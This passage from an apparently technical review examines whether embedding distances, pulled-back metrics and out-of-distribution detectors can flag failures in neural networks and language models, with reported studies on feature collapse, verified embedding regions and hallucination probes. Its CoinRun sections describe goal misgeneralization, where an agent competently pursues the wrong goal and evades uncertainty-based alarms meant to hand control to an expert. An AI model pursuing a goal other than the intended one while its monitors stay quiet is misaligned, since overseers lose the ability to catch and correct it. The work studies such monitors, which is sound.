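The coin example shows why the test can miss such data. A machine that always produces ten tails followed by 90 heads would pass, because the surprise of its output is exactly 46.9 bits every time. The test is also limited by its need for batches, since a monitor for a language model usually has to judge one prompt at a time. Typicality still depends on coordinates, too. In coordinates that flatten the density, every input has the same likelihood, so Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a typicality test would accept everything.

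### Whether agreement between embeddings is enough

A defender of learned distances can reply that the arbitrariness of the coordinates matters little in practice if separately trained networks give similar rankings. Tieman and Markou (2026) provide some evidence that they do in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 language models. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they measured the difference in meaning as the average cosine distance between the two models' replies, and they did this with each of three embedding models. The three rankings of the pairs had Spearman correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 with each other.

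That is strong agreement, but the embeddings ranked pairs of language models, not prompts. Each distance averages over about 50 replies per model to each prompt, which smooths out disagreements about individual texts. Monitoring also depends most on the extreme end of a ranking, where agreement is weaker. If the scores are normally distributed, two rankings with a Spearman correlation of 0.85 share a little under half of their top 1%, and two with a correlation of 0.92 share about 60%.

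Agreement between embeddings on a ranking also doesn't make the distance relevant to failure. In the same study, pairs of models that differed more in meaning gave the same wrong answer about as often as other pairs. With the models' accuracy held fixed, the correlation between difference in meaning and shared wrong answers averaged −0.019 for the embedding model used in the main analysis. Tieman and Markou found only a slight relation when they used the two stronger embeddings.

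Their main result also depended on the choice of embedding. They developed a different measure, based on how well two models' replies compress together, and tested whether it predicted shared errors when distance in meaning was held fixed. The correlation was −0.216 with one embedding and about half that, −0.106, with another, even though the two embeddings rank pairs similarly.

### Measuring distance by the change in output

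A more fundamental reply is to stop taking distances from the coordinates and take them from what the network does. A small step δ in a representation changes the model's probabilities for the next token, and the size of that change can serve as the length of the step. Mathematicians call this pulling a metric back from the output. The squared length is

δᵀ JᵀHJ δ, with H = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

J is the matrix that converts a small step in the representation into a change in the logits, and p is the list of next-token probabilities. H converts the change in logits into a change in the distribution. Half the squared length is approximately the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the step. *FishBack* (2026) derives this for steps at an intermediate layer. At the last layer, J is the matrix W of output weights, which gives the form WᵀHW in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large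 Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026).

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a step raises the first token's logit by 0.2. If the model gives each token a probability of 50%, the squared length of the step is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01. If it gives one token 99%, the squared length is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0004. The same step is about five times as long in the first case.

Unlike Euclidean distance, this length does not change when we rescale a coordinate. If we double a coordinate and halve the next layer's weights on it, δ doubles and J halves in that coordinate, so the length stays the same. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) proves a related result for models that generate data from hidden coordinates. Data can determine the pulled-back distances in such a model, but can determine the Euclidean ones only if the model's designers rule out any curvature.

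But the formula covers only very small steps, and replacing a word is a large one. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, tested how well it works for real edits. They took 200 messages they had written to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing a single token. They compared several distances between the original and edited messages with the actual change in the model's next-token distribution. The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over messages.

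| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Pulled back, measured at the original | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Pulled back, measured at the edited message | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Pulled back, added up along a straight line between them | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The result in the last row is impressive but of little use for prediction, because it requires six evaluations along the line, including one at the edited message, and a single ordinary run of that message gives the exact answer. Only the distance measured at the original message avoids running the edited one, and for Qwen3 it was no better than Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance could itself do little to rank the one-token edits, since they were all about equally far from the original.

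Some dependence on coordinates remains. A given path has the same length in all coordinates, but a line that is straight in one set may be curved in another. Using the shortest possible path would fix this, but Cavanagh and colleagues did not search for it. The result also isn't strictly a metric, because it assigns zero length to some directions. In Qwen3, a nine-token message has 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 coordinates, but they all pass through a final state of 1,024 numbers, so at least 8,192 independent directions have length zero at any point.

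### Sensitivity and failure

Even a perfect pulled-back distance would only measure how much the output changes, and a large change can be correct. If a customer changes a transfer from £10 to £40, the reply should change. Replacing "you" with "Vous" in the bank message "someone stole my card can you shut it down" made Qwen3 answer in French. This was the largest output change among the 50 edits, and distance along the straight line ranked it second. But the chatbot's instructions were to reply in the customer's language, so it isn't clear whether the French reply is a failure.

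A model can also fail without its output changing. If it confidently gives the same false answer to two versions of a question, the pulled-back distance between those versions is close to zero, even though both answers are wrong. If a reply begins correctly and goes wrong later, the distance doesn't reflect the error either, because it depends only on the model's predictions for the next token.

In the earlier bound on a prediction's error, a pulled-back distance would be a good measure of how much the prediction changes, but it gives no information about how much the true value changes.

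The same construction works for other outputs. Engineers could pull a distance back from a classifier that estimates the probability of a harmful reply, so that a long step would mean a large change in estimated risk. This distance would be much closer to what a safety case needs. But training the classifier requires labelled failures, and anyone who has the classifier can use it to estimate a prompt's risk without computing a distance.

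## Whether the representation keeps the differences that matter

A change of coordinates can alter which inputs lie close together, but it cannot recover a difference that the network has discarded. Suppose a network reads two numbers and keeps only the first. The inputs (3, 0) and (3, 50) then have the same representation, so any distance between their representations is zero. If the system fails whenever the second number is above 40, no distance learned from this representation can measure how close an input is to failure.

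This is feature collapse, and ordinary training encourages it. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a classifier may do better on its training data by discarding much of the input and relying on spurious correlations. The embeddings of new kinds of input can then fall among those of familiar ones, as dogs fell among cats in the demonstration by Li and colleagues.

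### Limits on shrinking and stretching

A common remedy is to constrain the network f so that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁·d(x, x') ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x'), with 0 < L₁ < L₂.

A map from inputs to representations is bi-Lipschitz if the distance between any two representations is at least L₁ and at most L₂ times the distance between their inputs, where L₁ is positive. The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing to the same representation. If L₁ is 0.5, inputs that are 10 apart have representations at least 5 apart. The upper bound prevents slight noise in an input from moving its representation far. If L₂ is 2, those representations are at most 20 apart.

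In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) get both bounds from residual blocks, which many modern networks use. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x, so its output is x + g(x). If g changes by at most α per unit of distance, it can cancel at most a fraction α of the difference between two inputs. One block therefore multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, and n blocks by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. The lower bound is useful only if α is below 1, because the correction g(x) = −x has α = 1 and turns every input into 0.

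They use spectral normalisation to keep α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At each training step, the method estimates this norm and multiplies the matrix by c divided by the norm if the norm exceeds a chosen limit c. For example, a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and another by 0.5 has a norm of 3. With c = 0.9, the method multiplies the matrix by 0.3, which reduces the two factors to 0.9 and 0.15.

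The guarantee is loose. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, L₁ is about 0.001 and L₂ about 58, so two pairs of inputs that are equally far apart can have embedding distances that differ by a factor of up to about 59,000. The bounds therefore rule out exact collapse but allow near-collapse. A smaller α tightens them, but it also keeps each block closer to the identity function, which limits what the network can learn.

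The constraint seems to help detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained a constrained network on CIFAR-10, fitted a normal distribution to each class's representations, and flagged pictures that had low density under these distributions. This method detected pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for the softmax probabilities of an ordinary network and 0.977 for an ensemble of five. For pictures from CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.913, 0.894 and 0.921. But the method differs from the ordinary network in its score as well as its constraint, so these results don't show how much the constraint contributes.

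### Why some inputs must collapse

An image classifier typically reduces thousands of pixel values to a few hundred numbers. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no map to fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz, which means keeping every distance within fixed multiples of the original.

In the simplest case, a continuous map from a plane to a line, some points arbitrarily far apart must have the same representation. On any circle in the plane, the value at a point minus the value at the opposite point has the opposite sign once the point has moved halfway round. The difference must therefore be zero somewhere along the way, and there the two opposite points share a value. This holds for circles of any size, so the two points can be as far apart as we like. The same thing happens in higher dimensions whenever a continuous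 map reduces the number of dimensions.

The proof covers all possible inputs, but real pictures fill only a small part of pixel space, so a network could still keep real pictures apart. Smith and colleagues offer a reason why many do. Convolutional networks shrink a picture by, in effect, keeping only every second pixel or so, which can lose fine detail but keeps broad shapes. Smith and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, residual blocks with α below 1 preserve the distance between blurred versions of two pictures.

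They tested pictures of clothing to see whether the corrections were too small to cancel these coarse differences. With the limit α below 1, the corrections were small enough for every pair tested, although the assumptions behind the proof held much less often. Engineers usually set α between 3 and 6, where the proof doesn't apply, but the corrections were still small enough for at least 92% of pairs in every block. However, the same was true for at least 86% of pairs with no limit, so ordinary training may already preserve most coarse differences. These results give little reassurance if failure depends on fine detail, such as a hairline fracture on an X-ray.

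Smith and colleagues also searched for collapsed pairs. They changed a picture in many small steps that each barely affected its representation, and ended up with a picture whose pixels were very different but whose representation was nearly the same. Such pairs seem rare among natural pictures, but an attacker could run the same search.

### The distance the constraint assumes

A bi-Lipschitz network preserves whatever distance d its designers choose, so d has to reflect the differences that matter. For images, d is usually the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which often doesn't reflect those differences.

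A picture 64 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, has 12,288 values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Raising every value by 10 makes the picture slightly brighter and changes it by a Euclidean distance of 10 × √12,288 ≈ 1,109. If erasing a coin that covers 5 × 5 pixels changes each of its 75 values by 100, the distance is only 100 × √75 ≈ 866. A constraint based on this distance therefore does more to preserve the difference in brightness than the difference between having the coin and not having it.

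For text, the problem is circular. Liu and colleagues write that a suitable distance between sentences would describe their similarity in meaning, not the number of edits between them. But a distance in meaning is what people hoped the representation would provide. The residual blocks of a language network take word embeddings as input, so spectral normalisation can at best preserve the distances between those embeddings, and those distances are learned too.

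Another remedy is to keep all the information and avoid choosing a distance. Designers can train a network to reconstruct its input from its representation, or build it from reversible steps. Glow, which is built from reversible steps, gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than the images it was trained on. It loses no information, but it also keeps irrelevant differences, which can mask the ones that matter.

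Postels and colleagues tested several of these remedies on increasingly corrupted images and simulated driving scenes. The methods detected unfamiliar data well, but their uncertainty estimates tracked the model's performance poorly as conditions changed. Preventing collapse is therefore not enough to make a method that detects unfamiliar inputs also detect failures.

### An agent that runs past the coin

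CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

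In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. This is hard for a failure alarm to detect because the agent can be confident in every action it takes toward that goal.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could ask for help in time. They also trained an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever an alarm score crossed its threshold, the expert chose the agent's next move. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help.

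Five of the scores measured uncertainty about the next move. Two used the probability of the most likely move or of the chosen one, two used the corresponding logits, and one used entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. All five helped the agent reach the coin more often than it did alone, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin.

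Two other detectors used Deep-SVDD, a method that trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. One took the raw image as input, and the other took the agent's representation from its second-to-last layer. The raw-image version was barely better than the uncertainty scores, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. The version using the agent's representation did better, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

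Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step. This clearly beat all five uncertainty scores and did about as well as the Deep-SVDD detectors, whose learned distance would have looked like a success without this baseline. They suspect random requests work because many come early, while the expert can still steer the agent to the coin.

To find out what a good alarm could achieve, the researchers trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Both did far better than every other method. The helper given the image handed control to the expert in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and 0% of steps without it. The helper given only the agent's representation did so in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It tended to hand over control near ledges, where many of the coins were.

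Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation does not capture the coin at all. That fits the training, in which running right always led to the reward, but the evidence is indirect. The second helper may have relied on ledges because they worked well enough. Training a probe to find the coin would be a more direct test. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would, which suggests the coin had some influence on its behavior.

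The second helper's success also shows that a representation can help prevent failure even if it omits the cause. Ledges were a good enough substitute for the coin, but the helper could learn this only from the test levels. Distance from the training data does not reveal this, because ledges were common in training.

A bi-Lipschitz constraint would have made the coin harder to discard, but would have preserved it only in proportion to the few pixels it covers, so the detector might have had the same trouble as the one that saw the raw image. Changing the training data worked better. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents reached it far more often, presumably because its position now affected the reward.

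### Verified regions and the sentences inside them

Text has a related problem, the embedding gap. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies it in classifiers that recognise certain questions, such as whether a chatbot is human. Software called a verifier can prove that a classifier gives the same label to every point in a region of embedding space. The proof covers infinitely many untested points, so it seems to provide the guarantee that tests on individual prompts could not.

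But the guarantee is about points in the embedding space, and most points in a region correspond to no sentence, so a proof may cover very little real text. The region may also contain a sentence whose meaning calls for a different label, and the classifier is then certain to label it wrongly.

Casadio and colleagues took 3,400 questions that ask whether the speaker is a robot. They made variants of each question by changing characters or words and by having Vicuna, a language model, rephrase it, then enclosed the embeddings of each question's variants in a box. They measured the gap by counting how many boxes contained at least one of 40,270 variants of questions that don't ask whether the speaker is a robot. They did the same for medical questions.

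| | Robot questions | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regions that the verifier could prove | 21.9% of 3,400 | 73.5% of 989 |
| Genuine variants inside proven regions | 21.7% | 70.6% |
| Regions containing a wrong sentence | 3 (0.09%) | 0 |
| Wrong sentences inside a region | 101 of 40,270 (0.25%) | 0 of 12,709 |

These figures are for the classifier with the most proven regions. The error rates are low, but for robot questions, nearly four fifths of the genuine variants fall outside every proven region. Larger regions would cover more sentences, but they are harder to prove. The 0.09% is a share of all 3,400 regions, of which only about 744 passed verification. If all three errors are among those, as the definition implies, the error rate for verified regions is about 0.4%. The count includes only the wrong sentences that the researchers tried.

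One intruder was "You a chump", a shortened version of "Are you a chump?", which differs by one word from a question about robots. Other cases may be due to doubtful labels, because people can disagree about which questions require a chatbot to say what it is.

The regions may also have included the wrong sentences from the start. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rephrasings of the robot questions. One judged that 78% still had the right label and the other judged that 70% did, and they often disagreed about which ones. Casadio and colleagues kept only variants whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.6, but the share that passed depended on the embedding model. Of Vicuna's rephrasings of genuine robot questions, 67% passed with one model and 82% with another.

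### Predicting the goal from the training

Because a representation may omit the cause of a failure, an alternative is to predict an agent's behaviour from its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with agents that navigate small mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and in most cases then trained it to reach a second object. Some mazes also contained a distractor. They tested the resulting 298 agents in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, to see which object the agent reached first.

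The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent, much as chess ratings score players, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also kept valuing features of earlier goals, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. If both goals were red, the agent learned to value red more and the second goal's shape less.

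Their model represents each agent with ten numbers, w. Each object has a list φ that marks its colour and shape, and its value to the agent is φ·Sw, where S is a matrix shared by all agents. Training on an object moves w until that object's value reaches a fixed level. If all values start at zero, training on object φ gives another object φ' this fraction of the trained object's value:

(φ'·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ).

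With the fitted matrix, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value, and a red ring about 25%. SSᵀ therefore acts as a similarity measure between objects. Brown and Young fitted it to agents' behavior in unfamiliar mazes, whereas a learned distance comes from what a network computes.

The model, which has 57 fitted parameters, predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered these figures to 79.0% and 71.7%. The predictions were almost as good for held-out training histories. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the behaviour of agents with two stages much better than chance. The order of the stages added little, since a version that ignored it scored 87.1%.

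This method can flag a wrong goal before deployment, and it doesn't require the agent's representation to contain the right features. But people have to list those features themselves. Someone applying it to CoinRun would have to think of "the right-hand end of the level" as a possible goal, and anyone who had thought of that could instead move the coin during training.

The method also needs many examples of behaviour outside training, so it is closer to a probe than to a distance from normal data. Brown and Young used one small network design, trained each agent only once, and knew every colour and shape in the mazes. Large language model training has no comparable short list of goals and features, and training hundreds of copies to fit the matrix would be far too expensive.

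## Whether wrong answers come from unfamiliar inputs

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A common explanation is that the question concerns something rare in the training data, so the model has to guess. If most hallucinations arose this way, a measure of unfamiliarity would also work as a way to detect errors in language models, even though unfamiliarity and error are different quantities in general.

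There is some evidence, from models that are now old, that wrong answers come from unfamiliar inputs. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, even though decoding is mechanical and the content of the sentence shouldn't matter. The same researchers later found that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did better than GPT-4 on many of their tasks but was still less accurate when the answer was unlikely.

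This kind of unfamiliarity would be hard to use as an alarm because it is a property of the answer, not the prompt. Likely and unlikely sentences are both strings of jumbled letters when encoded, so a monitor would have to decode them to tell which is unlikely.

### Surprising words in the prompt

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, tried to predict when language models would answer wrongly, using the probabilities that the models gave to the words of an input sentence before answering. Each sentence contained a phrase such as an idiom or a metaphor, and the models were asked whether the phrase was literal or figurative.

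The surprise of a token with probability p is −log₂ p, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. Perplexity depends only on the average surprise, so it can fail to reveal a single unusual token. For example, the average is 3 bits whether ten tokens have a surprise of 3 bits each or nine have 1 bit each and the tenth has 21.

Mi and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers on more detailed features. For each token, they computed the surprise, the entropy of the model's prediction, and how much the token changed the probability of the next one. One version used the mean and maximum of these measures over the sentence, and another also used their values within and around the phrase in question. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for detecting wrong answers. An F1 of 0 means the classifier caught no errors.

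| Data set and model | Average log-probability | Sentence features | Phrase features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idioms, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Idioms, Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |
| Metaphors (TroFi), Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 20.9 | 42.1 |
| Metaphors (TroFi), Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 26.1 | 35.2 |
| Names standing for something else, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| Names standing for something else, Qwen2.5 14B | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.2 |

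The zeros probably make the average understate how well the scores separate errors from correct answers. When errors are uncommon and the evidence is weak, a yes-or-no classifier may never predict an error, even if its score ranks errors slightly above correct answers. An AUROC would have shown that ranking. The high scores in the last two rows are also misleading because, as with the thresholds for steel strength, a trivial rule can do as well. If Qwen is wrong on 78% of the items, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 88%, the same as using its average log-probability.

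The idiom and metaphor results are better evidence that the details of the prompt carry information that the average loses. In a test on common nouns used figuratively, surprise was less useful than two other details. Removing it from Qwen's sentence features lowered F1 by 10 points, while removing entropy lowered it by 21 and removing each token's influence on the next lowered it by 28. The best results also relied on annotations marking the difficult phrase, which a monitor for ordinary prompts would not have. The errors in these tests are misreadings of a sentence, which may have different causes from false statements about the world.

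### Objects that models overlook

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make more errors on unfamiliar material. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on whether they could tell if a photograph of an everyday scene or city street contained a certain kind of object. Each question came in a positive and a negative form, so a model that always said yes would score 50%.

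They used CLIP and BLIP-2, two networks that score how well a label matches an image, to decide which objects were unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). An object counted as OOD if its label had a very low score or some other label scored higher. Most of these objects are common things, such as cars and people, but they are in the background or look unusual.

GPT-4o correctly answered 91.95% of questions about ordinary objects, 73.37% of those about objects that one of the two networks flagged, and 65.13% of those about objects that both flagged. Its error rate rose from 8% to 35%. Guessing gives 50%, so 65.13% is the score expected from answering 30% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessing on the rest. For ordinary objects, the equivalent of that 30% is 84%. All ten models did worse on the objects that both networks flagged.

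CLIP and BLIP-2 can predict GPT-4o's errors even though they have no access to its representations. However, an object that both networks miss may be small or partly hidden, in which case the errors would come from poor visibility as much as from unfamiliarity.

Lin and colleagues compared the objects flagged as out-of-distribution (OOD) with objects that an object detector was uncertain about, which they regard as in-distribution. On photographs from the same collection, five of nine models did worse on the detector's difficult objects than on the OOD ones, so unfamiliar objects are not the main source of difficulty for some models. Qwen2.5-VL was right on 95.9% of ordinary objects, 78.3% of OOD objects and 64.3% of the detector's difficult objects. GPT-4o had more trouble with the OOD objects. It was right on 93.3% of ordinary objects, 70.5% of OOD objects and 82.5% of the detector's difficult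 objects.

### A detector borrowed from image classification

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, compare a hallucination to the wrong label that an image classifier must give to an object outside its classes. They suggest that OOD detectors built for images could also catch hallucinations. Their method has four steps:

1. Treat each choice of a token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible label. The model's last hidden layer gives a representation z, and token v gets the logit w_v·z + b_v, where w_v is a list of weights and b_v a constant.
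2. Compute a certainty score from z.
3. Average the score over all the tokens of the response.
4. Flag the response if the average falls below a threshold.

They tried two scores for the second step, both taken from OOD detectors for images. NCI measures how closely z points in the direction of the chosen token's weights, starting from the average representation μ of the training data. fDBD measures how far z would have to move before a rival token c tied with the chosen token ĉ:

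((w_ĉ − w_c)·z + b_ĉ − b_c) / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖.

It divides this distance by ‖z − μ‖ and averages the result over many rivals. Suppose the predicted token has a logit of 5, a rival has a logit of 3, and their weights differ by a vector of length 4. To make the logits equal, z would have to move by at least (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. If z is 10 away from μ, the score for this rival is 0.5/10 = 0.05.

The numerator is the margin between two logits, so fDBD measures how easily the model's choice could change rather than how far the input lies from familiar ones. Only μ involves a reference set. Liu and colleagues replaced μ with the point where all tokens have logits as equal as possible, because the training data of language models is enormous and often secret. That point is zero for models without the constants b_v.

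They also tried NCI with a real average for μ, taken from the training questions of the common-sense benchmark CSQA. This version came closest to comparing an answer with known data, but it was the least useful for detecting wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.632 for the response's perplexity and 0.661 for NCI with the replacement for μ.

The next table gives AUROCs on CSQA and two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K and AQuA. The "best baseline" is the best of ten existing methods in that test. The ten methods include perplexity, asking the model whether its answer is true, and checking whether several answers to the same question agree.

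| Test and model | Perplexity | Best baseline | NCI | fDBD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.696 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| AQuA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| CSQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| AQuA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

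fDBD won or tied for first place every time, and it adds almost nothing to the time a model takes to answer. But its lead over the best baseline is between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. For Llama on CSQA, using only the runner-up token gave 0.686, compared with 0.692 for the best choice of 1,000 rivals, so most of the information was in the ordinary margin.

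They also count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including arithmetic mistakes. The method, which came from research on out-of-distribution detection, gives a good confidence score, but its success is not evidence that the wrong answers came from unfamiliar questions.

### Distance between answers

Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, measured distances to reference sets. They asked two models 64 questions about the period from September 2022 to September 2023. Llama 2's training data ended as that period began and Llama 3's ended after it, so the researchers labelled all of Llama 2's answers as hallucinations and all of Llama 3's as correct.

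They reduced each answer to a few keywords and embedded these with BERT, an older language model. For a new answer, they measured the distances to all the earlier answers in each group. They then assigned the new answer to the group for which these distances looked more like the typical distances between the group's own answers.

The best accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other settings in the same table ranged from 47% to 63%, and the researchers chose the best one after seeing the test results. That setting reduced each answer to a single keyword and used the distance (Σᵢ√|xᵢ − yᵢ|)², which isn't a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. The distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 4, but the distances from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (1, 0) to (1, 1) add up to only 2.

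A bigger problem with the labels is that every "hallucination" came from Llama 2 and every "correct" answer from Llama 3, so the detector may have learned to tell the two models' writing apart. Ricco and colleagues acknowledge that some of Llama 3's answers may also have been false. They rank their method second among eleven, but they took the other methods' accuracies from tests on a different data set. The 66% is therefore weak evidence that false answers lie in a different part of the embedding space.

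### Famous people and false facts

A better test would check one model's own answers against known facts and find out what the model relied on when it was wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is".

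As a model completes such a sentence, a mechanism called attention carries information from the person's name to the position where the answer will appear. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions before and after, P and Q:

JS = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

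It is 0 bits if the two distributions are the same and 1 bit if they have no outcome in common. The researchers then sorted the answers into three classes:

- Factual associations are correct answers.
- Associated hallucinations are wrong answers for which blocking changed the predictions by more than the average for correct answers. The model was drawing on something it had learned about the person.
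- Unassociated hallucinations are the remaining wrong answers, which depended less on who the person was.

To illustrate the difference, they use the example of Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago" in text. A model that has learned this link may wrongly say he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu. The same link also helps it complete true sentences. Their example of a true sentence, that Obama studied in Chicago, is in fact false, though the link between the two names makes that mistake easy. He taught law there but earned his degrees in New York and in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

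Made-up numbers can illustrate what the test would find. Suppose only Chicago and Honolulu are possible answers, and Obama's name raises Chicago's logit by 3 relative to Honolulu's. The words "taught law in" favour neither city, and "was born in" raises Honolulu's logit by 0.5. Suppose also that the name of an unknown person, Brenda Johnston, raises Portland's logit by only 0.2 relative to that of a single rival answer.

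| Model's answer | Probability | Probability with the name blocked | JS divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obama taught law in Chicago (true) | 95% | 50% | 0.21 bits |
| Obama was born in Chicago (false) | 92% | 38% | 0.26 bits |
| Brenda Johnston was born in Portland (false) | 55% | 50% | 0.002 bits |

If the threshold is the true answer's 0.21, the false claim about Obama is an associated hallucination and the one about Johnston is unassociated. A confidence alarm set at 80% would catch the claim about Johnston but miss the one about Obama. The two sentences about Obama would be a steep pair in the smoothness bound, because the model treats them almost alike even though one is true and the other false.

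In the real data, Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's numbers were similar. Cheang and colleagues then measured how well several scores separated each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table below gives the AUROCs. For the first three rows, they trained a probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers and tested it on 200 others of each.

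| Score | Unassociated: Llama / Mistral | Associated: Llama / Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the name's representation | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's representation | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.48 / 0.52 |

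The last row is the most direct test of whether unfamiliarity predicts errors. Page views roughly measure how often a person appears in the training data, and they involve no neural network. They detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes did. This means many false answers come from unfamiliar subjects. For associated hallucinations, page views and the probability of the answer were no better than guessing.

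The class definitions could explain part of this gap. Associated hallucinations had to depend strongly on the name to be classed as such, so they were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. The probes could still have found some other difference between true and false answers, but the best one reached only 0.69 with 2,000 labelled examples to learn from.

Unfamiliar names also don't produce the outliers that a distance alarm is meant to detect. In one of Llama's later layers, the representations from which it predicts the answer were closer together for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, with average pairwise cosine distances of about 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. When the model has learned little about a person, the name barely changes the representation, so these inputs cluster. A probe can learn where this cluster is, but an alarm that flags inputs with no close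 neighbours could miss it and might even flag famous people instead.

### Probes that score almost perfectly

These results seem to conflict with *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, linear probes on a single layer separated true from false answers with AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000. The lowest scores were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the highest were on simple facts such as capital cities.

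The main difference is where the false answers came from. Aiersilan took both the true and the false answers from the benchmarks and had the models read them. A model that reads "The capital of France is Berlin" may well represent it differently from the true version, because the sentence contradicts what the model has learned and the model would never have given that answer. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, every false answer was the model's own. Mistakes that contradict what a model has learned are much easier to detect than mistakes that follow from it.

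The false answers may also have been recognisable without knowing the facts. Language models wrote the false answers in HaluEval, where the probes scored at least 0.997. A much simpler score, based on how widely the model's first layer spread its attention, separated them from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied evidence supports the answer. But a first layer can do little to check a fact, so differences in length or style may partly explain the result.

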